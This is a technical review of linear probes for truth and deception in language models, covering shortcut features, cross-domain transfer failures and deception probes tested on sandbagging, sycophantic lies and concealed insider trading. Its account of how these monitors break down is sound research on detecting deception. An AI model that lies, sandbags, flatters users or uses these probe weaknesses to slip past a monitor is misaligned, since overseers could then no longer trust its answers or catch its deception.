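Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeats their analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 9%, but by layer 12 each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the flipping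 one was weakening. The researchers conclude that Bürger and colleagues had measured the model partway through this shift, and that the two-dimensional subspace isn't a universal property of how models represent truth.

These shares fit the formula well. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, the shares are proportional to |t_G|² and |t_P|². A probe trained on affirmative statements should then reverse the labels of negated ones at layer 7, be near chance on them at layer 12, and classify them correctly once the general direction is the longer of the two. The study found reversal in layers 4 to 10 and good transfer in the middle layers. These results support the formula only approximately, because the study used logistic regression and the formula describes a difference-of-means probe.

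The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how many negated statements a training set would need to avoid the reversal. If a fraction q of the training statements is affirmative, the difference of means points along t_G + (2q − 1)t_P. At layer 7, this direction would rank negated statements correctly only if 2q − 1 were below 9/38, or about 0.24. At least 38% of the statements would have to be negated, so adding a few sentences with "not" would not remove the reversal.

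The study describes the early probes as primarily capturing sentence polarity. But polarity is constant in a dataset of affirmative statements, so it can't help a probe separate true from false there. Close association is a better candidate because it would produce both the high scores on affirmative statements and the reversal on negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite for the affirmative and negated versions. The two directions were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers. The formula gives this sequence as t_G grows relative to t_P, because t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P are nearly opposite when t_P is much longer, perpendicular when the two have equal length, and nearly parallel when t_G is much longer.

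Results vary between models as well as between layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two kinds of comparison shared a direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the most visible groups reflected surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". Size doesn't fully explain these differences, because Bürger and colleagues found that both kinds of comparison separated along the general direction in an 8-billion-parameter model from the next Llama generation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested truth directions on logical transformations of simple statements and on harder question-answering benchmarks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that their directions generalised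 well to the transformed statements and less well to the benchmarks, for reasons that remain unclear.

The choice of token can also matter. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a group whether or not they were true.

### Random words and methods without labels

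Some researchers have tried to find truth without labels, since labels are unavailable for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions of the text, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the sum over all questions of

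(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than the model's knowledge would meet these conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, can meet them. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the other is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

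In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews that were each followed by a claim that the review's sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the examples and "Shed" to the end of the rest, then took the activation at the last token. Without the added words, the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well. With them, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Principal component analysis and a clustering method mostly sorted the examples by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on its random starting weights, and in many runs it sorted the two words with 100% accuracy.

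Both versions of an example end in the same word. Principal component analysis and the clustering method work on the difference between the two versions' activations, so any shift that "Banana" causes equally in both cancels. To dominate the difference, the word must change how the activation responds to "positive" or "negative" earlier in the text.

Labels would change the outcome because an unsupervised method such as principal component analysis finds directions of high variance, while a supervised probe uses covariance with truth. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, if the word now agrees with truth in only 50% of cases, as a randomly planted word does, the truth coordinate has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and the word coordinate has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The largest principal component is therefore the word coordinate, which identifies the word 97.7% of the time and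 truth 50% of the time. The supervised difference of class means is (2, 0), which gives the word no weight.

Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, but they report its accuracy on the training data, which doesn't show how it would do on new examples. Planting "Banana" at random also did more than the labels to keep the probe from relying on the word. If "Banana" had followed mostly correct claims, it would have helped a supervised probe predict the labels.

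The planted words' effect on the unsupervised methods varied with the model and the task. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, the correct answer remained more prominent than the planted word, and principal component analysis still found the correct answer. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was more resistant to the planted words, although CCS still found them in some runs.

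A more natural phrase could have the same effect. When reviews included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention was enough for Chinchilla, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the claim that followed, rather than the opinion itself.

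*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial remedy, which is to group similar activations and normalise each group separately. This removes the average difference between the "Banana" and "Shed" examples. In a repeat of the random-word experiment, the largest principal component separated the examples by correct label instead of by planted word. This is an easy case, because the words were unrelated to the answers. If most "Banana" examples were true, normalising would also remove some of the truth signal, as erasing a correlated word's direction does.

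### Models that give wrong answers when "Bob" appears

A word in the prompt can also change a model's answer without changing what a probe can read from the model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". When checking addition, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Another task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. With "Bob" in the prompt, the model itself uses a learned keyword shortcut, and its answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not", "nobody" or "never".

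Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts containing "Alice", where the model's answer always matches the correct answer, and tested them on prompts containing "Bob", where the two often differ. This tests whether the probes track the correct answer or the model's own output.

They scored the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

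The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe for the correct answers on "Alice" prompts. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on "Bob" prompts. A score of 0% means the probe reveals no more of the truth than Bob's answers do, and 100% means it does as well as if the model were answering truthfully. In a harder version of the test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones.

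| Probe | "Alice" to "Bob" | Easy "Alice" to hard "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 89% | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt's last token | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means on the prompt's last token | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

In the harder test, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. On the task where Bob bases his answers on negation words, that method recovered 98% of the gap in the easier test and 86% in the harder one. These figures are averages, and the method did worse on some data, recovering only 40% on a set of science questions in the harder test.

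These results show that a truth probe can stay accurate when a word reverses many of the model's answers. They are weaker evidence about keyword shortcuts in the probe itself, because "Bob" never appeared in the probes' training data and so could not become associated with a label. The models are also artificial, since Mallen and colleagues trained them to answer correctly in one context and wrongly in another. Mallen and colleagues point out that a real model might use the same untruthful mechanism everywhere and give wrong answers only on questions people can't check. A probe trained on verified answers would then have no truthful context like Alice's to learn from.

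CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained only on Alice's easy prompts, but 15% when trained on all the prompts. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest it may have done worse because the difference between "Alice" and "Bob" prompts became a prominent feature that competed with truth. Mallen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They did try to use the probes to flag prompts on which the model's answers might be untrustworthy. Their detector measured how unusual the combination of probe scores from every layer was compared with Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The name alone could in principle be enough to produce this result. But the detector did worse on the tasks where the models hadn't properly learned Bob's errors, even though the name was there too. This suggests that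 it responded at least partly to the change in behaviour.

As with negation, the choice of layer made a large difference, but here the later layers were less reliable. Probes from the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while probes from later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over chance, measured on data like its training set, is at least 95% of the best layer's. That rule would go wrong for a probe trained only on affirmative city statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such a probe is already nearly perfect on affirmative statements at layer 8, so the rule would probably choose a layer near there, where the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

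## What happens when the probe is moved to another domain

Moving a probe from statements about cities to questions about biology changes the topic, wording and format all at once, whereas adding "not" to a sentence or a name to a prompt changes only one word. The move is also closer to how people would use a probe. Some probes stay almost as accurate after the move, some drop to chance, and a few rank false answers above true ones. Shortcuts can cause these failures, but other causes can produce the same scores, and a probe that relies on a shortcut can also succeed in the new domain.

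### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table of probe scores with one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset. The diagonal holds each probe's score on held-out examples from its own domain, and the other cells hold its scores on other domains. The table needn't be symmetrical, because a probe trained on cities may work on biology while one trained on biology fails on cities.

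Marks and Tegmark's experiments with simple statements contain all three possible outcomes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on baselines for probes, lists these accuracies for their difference-of-means probes:

| Training statements | Test statements | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.55 |

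An accuracy of 0.97 means the probe stayed accurate in the new domain. The 0.55 is close to chance, and the 0.07 is a reversal, with the probe getting 93% of the statements wrong.

If the probe scores about as well in the new domain, it must be using something that predicts the label in both domains. A score near chance suggests that this feature is missing from the new domain or is unrelated to the label there. In a reversal, the feature is still present but now goes with the opposite label. Flipping the probe's sign would fix this, but a user would need labelled examples from the new domain to know that.

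Accuracy near 50% can also come from a misplaced cut-off, even when the probe still ranks true statements above false ones well. AUROC can distinguish this case from one where the ranking itself has got worse.

### Probes that fail in a new domain

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and researchers have often used it to train truth probes. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used its questions and answers to train probes on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, then tested them on eight other datasets. The logistic regression probe's accuracy fell from 82% on held-out TruthfulQA examples to an average of 54% on the other datasets, and the difference-of-means probe's accuracy fell from 77% to 51%.

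They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, none of which was a kind of task they tested on. The average for logistic regression rose to 69%. They also asked the model directly whether each answer was correct. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Test dataset | Probe trained on TruthfulQA | Probe trained on 41 datasets | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
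| TriviaQA | 54.7 | 71.4 | 68.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 51.3 | 76.9 | 82.3 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 58.1 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 52.3 | 80.7 | 66.0 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 62.3 | 70.7 | 53.7 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 50.0 | 64.4 | 51.9 |
| CoPA (cause and effect) | 46.5 | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| Average | 54.4 | 69.2 | 63.3 |

Variety mattered more than quantity. Ten examples from each training dataset did about as well as 800.

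These results are weaker evidence about the probe's direction than they first appear. As Liu and colleagues write the formula, their probe has no constant term, so it classifies an answer as true whenever w·h is positive. The TruthfulQA difference-of-means probe scored between 49.6% and 53.1% on all eight datasets, which is what a probe would score if it gave nearly every example the same label. Some of the loss may therefore come from the cut-off rather than the direction, and training on many datasets could fix the cut-off too. The 41 training datasets also included long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so two of the test sets weren't entirely new.

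In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes transferred fairly well among three sets of general-knowledge questions. Most other transfers lowered AUROC substantially, and the biology and arithmetic probes transferred little to other datasets. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, a misplaced cut-off can't explain these results.

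Azizian and colleagues compared the probe directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well between the two datasets, were above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59. They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes shared more than 30% of their non-zero coordinates, but most pairs shared less than 15%. They conclude that models have several geometries of truth, one for each kind of task.

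"Orthogonal" is a strong word for this. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far more similar than chance would produce. Sparse probes can also exaggerate differences, because when several coordinates carry the same information, the sparsity penalty may keep different ones for different tasks.

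Moving probes to a new task still made them much less useful in practice. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks, applied them to the seventh, and aimed to mislabel at most 30% of its wrong answers as correct. With ordinary cut-offs, the average was 34%, and in the worst fifth of cases it was at least 69%. A stricter method of setting the cut-off lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then identified only 24% of the correct answers.

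The source of the text may matter as well as the task. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built true–false datasets from the output of the model under study. They confirmed some of the earlier findings in two open models, but generalising to this model-generated text remained difficult.

Deception probes also do worse outside their training domain. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight kinds of model behaviour, and deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain changed.

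A test from August 2026 covered every pairing of training and test dataset for five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The three datasets were released by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and contain role-play dialogues, simulated insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one could. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468.

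That near-chance average includes a consistent reversal. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, averaging about 0.21, so the other 25 tests averaged about 0.52.

It's harder to tell what these probes learned about deception. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the replies, so the small models were only reading another model's deception. The sandbagging data also contain a possible shortcut, because most of the deceptive replies answer questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, while most of the honest ones answer questions from a general exam. In a later check, the source of the question alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Even in the smallest model, a probe trained on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples. The topic could explain much of that score, though no experiment has shown that the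 probes use it.

### Probes that keep working

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, obtained much better transfer. They assembled true and false examples of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
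| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

The probes used activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the reply. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to some benchmarks in which the model lies to achieve a goal, though less consistently.

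These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the fitting method by how well probes transferred among these same five datasets. For four of the datasets, the language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote the true claims and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "never". If these words are more common in false claims on all four topics, a probe that uses them will transfer between topics. Ying and colleagues tried to prevent this by also changing numbers and swapping names, but they acknowledge that generated data may contain spurious features. Transfer involving the ethical examples is harder to explain this way, since they come from an older collection and use a different format.

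The same probes almost entirely failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For one of these, a dataset of sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its first answer to agree with the user. The honest examples use the same biographies and questions, but the user favours the answer the model had already given.

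In the other, "expectation-inverted" dataset, each statement follows the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. A probe that followed literal truth whatever the prompt would rank these examples backwards and score near 0, while one that followed honesty, as these labels define it, would score near 1. The observed score of about 0.55 is close to neither. Probes trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary datasets, which suggests that they had partly learned literal truth with the labels swapped.

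*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect transfer for a deception probe between geography, science and history. Nyoma collected an honest answer and a lie from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for each of 12 facts per subject, and trained a probe on one subject at a time. Each probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both of the other subjects.

A shared prompt format could explain these results. Every lie followed a request to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the game instruction would separate the two groups in any subject, because the instruction stays the same when the subject changes. Nyoma raises this possibility and says a stricter test would train on one way of eliciting lies and test on another. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which is also consistent with the probe detecting a feature as simple as the prompt's wording.

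A separate experiment in *Rift* counts somewhat against this explanation. Nyoma moved deception probes between model families by representing each activation as its similarity to a set of reference examples. The average AUROC was 0.933, and it was 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. The probes therefore can't have depended only on the wording of one template, although lying and honest prompts might still differ in similar ways across formats.

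### Why a failed transfer need not mean a shortcut

Liu and colleagues ask whether probes trained on one dataset capture truthfulness or only fit spurious patterns in that dataset. A probe could also fail in a new domain because the model encodes truth differently there, because the relevant information is at another token or layer, or because the model has not learned the answers.

The last explanation, that the model lacks the relevant information, is the easiest to check. On the science exams in Liu and colleagues' table, the TruthfulQA probe got 51% right, while the model got 82% when asked. The model evidently had information that the probe missed. On HellaSwag, asking the model gave only 52%, so a lack of information looks more plausible there, but the probe trained on 41 datasets reached 64%. Missing information may limit how well any probe can do on some of these datasets, but that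 would not explain why the TruthfulQA probe did so much worse.

Another check is to train a new probe in the new domain. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes restricted to a few dimensions transferred poorly from TruthfulQA. Across eight models, new probes trained on each target dataset had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.96 on science questions, 0.79 to 0.95 on fact-checking, and 0.61 to 0.89 on common-sense questions. The paper concludes that the failure was "one of orientation, not of absence". These scores show that the activations contain something that predicts correctness in each dataset. But each new probe could be using a shortcut of its own, so a high score in its own domain doesn't prove that the model represents truth there.

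Ying and colleagues found evidence that the model itself affects transfer. They compared base models with the chat models that developers trained from them. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. The training statements were the same, so an association between a word and the label in those statements can't by itself explain the difference. In the Qwen models, the gap appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so it also depends on how the probe is fitted.

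Probe results can also vary with the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual statements and in later ones for reasoning. A probe fixed at an early layer might therefore fail on reasoning because the model hasn't yet computed the answer. This is less likely to explain Azizian and colleagues' results, since they found similar patterns at the last layer and at three-quarters of the model's depth.

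The position of a claim can affect how well a probe works, even if the wording stays the same. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed 5,202 true and false statements in short conversations that end with the assistant making the claim. They then lengthened the conversations by adding small talk after the claim. Probes trained on the bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation didn't fix the poor transfer to longer ones. Because the claims were the same throughout, the failure can't come from a word that was associated with truth in one dataset but not in the other.

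The probes read the activation at the last token, and Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the small talk drew the model's attention away from the claim. They trained and tested the probes on conversations with an added closing phrase that asks the model to consider whether the conversation contains a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in both 8-billion-parameter models they tested. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from ending every conversation in the same way.

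Chat formatting may cause a similar problem. Von Klinski and colleagues note that a truth probe trained on bare statements about cities and Spanish words can perform poorly in a chat setting.

In September 2026 a follow-up to the test of five small models examined whether averaging over the whole reply had caused the reversal on sandbagging. It used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 912 sandbagging examples. One probe was fitted to activations averaged over all the tokens of the role-play replies, and another to averages over the last four tokens. The experiment also replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gives the same answer without the reasoning. The AUROCs were:

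| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

With the original replies, averaging only the last four tokens turned a clear reversal into a score slightly above chance. The texts and labels were the same, so the reversal depended on the measuring procedure as well as on the model and the data. Replacing the original replies with a fixed sentence raised the score under one averaging rule and lowered it under the other. The 95% interval for the difference between these two changes was 0.350 to 0.448. The replacement removed both the model's reasoning and the original format, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the replies mattered. In earlier exploratory runs on other models, removing only the formatting tags made little difference.

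### General and local truth directions in one model

Azizian and colleagues take poor transfer as evidence that each task has its own truth direction. Ying and colleagues argue for what they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, that a model can contain both general and domain-specific truth directions. They argue that a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of the two, so a general direction could exist even if the probe fails in other domains.

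A probe trained on all the datasets at once, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted ones, did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. At least one direction therefore works for every dataset in the collection.

But this doesn't show that the model has a single general representation of truth. Suppose that a city probe w₁ gives every medical statement the same score, and a medical probe w₂ gives every city statement the same score. On city statements, the combined direction w₁ + w₂ produces the score

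(w₁ + w₂)·h = w₁·h + constant

so it ranks them exactly as w₁ does. By the same reasoning, it ranks medical statements as w₂ does. The sum works in both domains even though neither part of it is general. Azizian and colleagues saw something much like this. Training on all seven tasks gave about the same performance as adding up the seven separate probes, and both came close to the probes trained for each task. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction might be a sum of this kind.

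A test that leaves the target domain out of the training data is more informative, because no part of the sum can then come from that domain. Two such tests seem to conflict because they use different baselines. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six tasks left large losses on the seventh, compared with a probe trained on the seventh task itself. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that training on several other datasets raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points over training on just one, for science and common-sense questions in three models. Liu and colleagues' figures allow both comparisons. Their 69% is 15 points better than training on TruthfulQA alone and 10 points worse than the 79% they reached when the training data also included the test datasets. Training on a mixture therefore recovers some of what a single dataset misses, but not everything a probe can learn in the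 target domain.

Azizian and colleagues also used labels from the target task to search for the best combination of the six other probes. Even the best combination did worse than the target task's own probe. The target task therefore had useful information outside the directions those six probes had found, though this could have been a shortcut specific to that task as easily as a form of truth specific to it.

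Ying and colleagues' second line of evidence concerns the angle between probes. They argue that the ordinary cosine is misleading because it gives every dimension the same importance. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes may have very different weights on the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores much. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

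cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, so they appear nearly opposite. With the covariance included, the cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

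Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.95 for the weighted measure and at most about 0.55 for the ordinary cosine. Low cosines between probes are therefore poor evidence that a model encodes truth separately in each domain.

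The formula also helps explain why the fit is so close. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. If the target domain's own probe is almost perfect, another probe will do well there to the extent that the two probes' scores agree. Computing the measure requires the target domain's own probe, and therefore labels from that domain. The measure also can't distinguish probes that agree because both track truth from probes that agree because both respond to the same word.

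Ying and colleagues' third method separates general from local directions. It builds on iterative nullspace projection, a form of concept erasure that removes one direction at a time. They first train a probe on all the datasets together and scale its direction to a vector v of length 1. They then replace every activation h with

h − (h·v)v

which removes its component along v. After this, no probe can use that direction. A new probe trained on what is left must find another one, perpendicular to the first, and the procedure repeats.

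The researchers removed five directions that worked across all the datasets, then did the same for directions that worked across smaller groups of datasets. Finally, they trained on each dataset separately. Most of the directions found in this last step worked well on the dataset they came from but were close to chance on the others. The first general direction, by contrast, classified 85% to 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the dataset.

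This is good evidence that the activations contain some predictors of the labels that work across many datasets and others that work in only one. It doesn't show that the second kind represent truth, because a keyword shortcut would also produce a direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset and nowhere else. Kumar and colleagues' result on correlated features also applies to every step, since each probe in the sequence may remove a mixture of truth and features correlated with it.

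Ying and colleagues found intermediate cases with a different erasure method, LEACE, which removes all linear information about a label. When they erased truth information for one domain, new probes trained on the other domains still worked almost perfectly on their own data. These probes transferred to some domains but failed on others, and the pattern depended on which domain's truth information had been erased. A model fitted to all these scores assigned most of the shared information to groups of three to six domains.

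They also tested whether the directions affect what a model does by shifting activations in Llama-8B along each one and comparing the log-probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer on 1,024 factual questions. The local directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5%, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. This is some evidence that the local directions are connected with how the model answers questions, but the effect is too small to show whether any one of them is a shortcut.

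### What a transfer matrix cannot decide

Keyword shortcuts and separate truth directions for each domain can produce the same matrix. Suppose that probes for city statements and medical statements both have an AUROC of 0.9 in their own domain and 0.5 in the other. Each probe may be detecting a word that accompanies most true statements in its domain, such as "officially" for cities and "clinically" for medicine. Or the model may encode truth about cities and truth about medicine along separate directions, each with some errors, while the wording has no effect.

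If the shifts have the same directions and sizes in both situations, the activations have the same distribution. The fitted probes, every cell of the matrix, the cosines and the results of nullspace projection will then also be the same, since they are all calculated from the activations. Telling the situations apart requires something else, such as statements in which the word does not match the statement's truth value.

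A classifier that sees only the text can also help rule out explanations for a probe's transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* trains one on the wording of the source statements, without activations or knowledge of the world, and applies it unchanged to the target statements. From number comparisons to Spanish translations, it scored 0.49, while the truth probes scored 0.97. The wording available to this classifier therefore doesn't explain the probes' success.

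The same kind of classifier scored 0.00 when moved from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements. It had presumably learned which numbers tend to make a "larger than" statement true, and those same numbers tend to make a "smaller than" statement false. The probe from LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.07 on this move, so wording alone could explain its reversal. But a probe that represented the order of the two numbers, regardless of the word between them, would also reverse.

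## When the instruction gives the answer away

To train a lie probe, researchers need examples of a model lying, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. That instruction then appears in every dishonest example and no honest ones. In the invented geography dataset, "officially" matched the truth label in 90% of the statements, but a word such as "dishonest" in the prompt can match the label in every example, so a probe has no exceptions from which to learn to ignore it.

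Restricting the probe to the reply's tokens doesn't remove the problem, because the instruction still affects those activations through attention. Running the reply through the model without the prompt prevents this.

### Paired instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained several deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. For one, they inserted a true statement as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. (The expectation-inverted dataset uses nearly the same dishonest instruction.) They fitted logistic regression to the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain the omission with the example "The blue whale is the", which ends before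 the claim is true or false.

Every statement appears in both classes, so neither its topic nor its wording can predict the label. This pairing rules out keyword shortcuts in the reply, but the classes then differ only in which instruction came first. The pairing also means the training set contains no lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Jayabahu quotes, that the inserted facts "contain no actual deception".

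Jayabahu tried a similar design with inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so none of them could be a lie. A probe still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. The AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when the test used new wordings and new examples. A high score on this kind of data shows that the probe can detect the instruction, but not that it can detect a lie.

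Letting the model write its own replies helps only if it sometimes disobeys. Suppose it lies at rate d_h when told to be honest and at rate d_d when told to be dishonest, with equal numbers of each instruction. The label "told to lie" then agrees with the label "lied" at the rate

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

In Jayabahu's experiments, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so its compliance rate was 1 and the two labels always matched. Llama-3.1-8B lied in about 12% of cases when told to be honest and 69% when told to be dishonest, which gives a compliance rate of about 0.785. The roughly one-fifth of cases where it disobeyed could show which label a probe follows.

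Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The label now depends on the reply, and no one orders the character to lie, but the incentive in the scenario can still predict the label.

The paired-instruction probe transferred well to new kinds of deception, with reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The tests included models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. The insider-trading result is good evidence that the probe learned something more general than the wording of its training prompts, because the model in that test lies without being instructed to.

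That more general feature need not be lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote that the probe partly depends on "is the scenario deception related", not only on whether the reply is deceptive. Such a probe would do well on any test where the honest replies come from more innocent scenarios than the lies do. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that their own version flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

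Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the cut-off, and got 73.2% after correcting it. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

### How much depends on the prompt

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 paired-instruction probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

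They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a reply. The design nearly guarantees that the probes don't detect content, since each statement appears equally often with both labels. It is less certain that they detect intention, because an instruction to deceive also changes which replies would be obedient and which would be expected.

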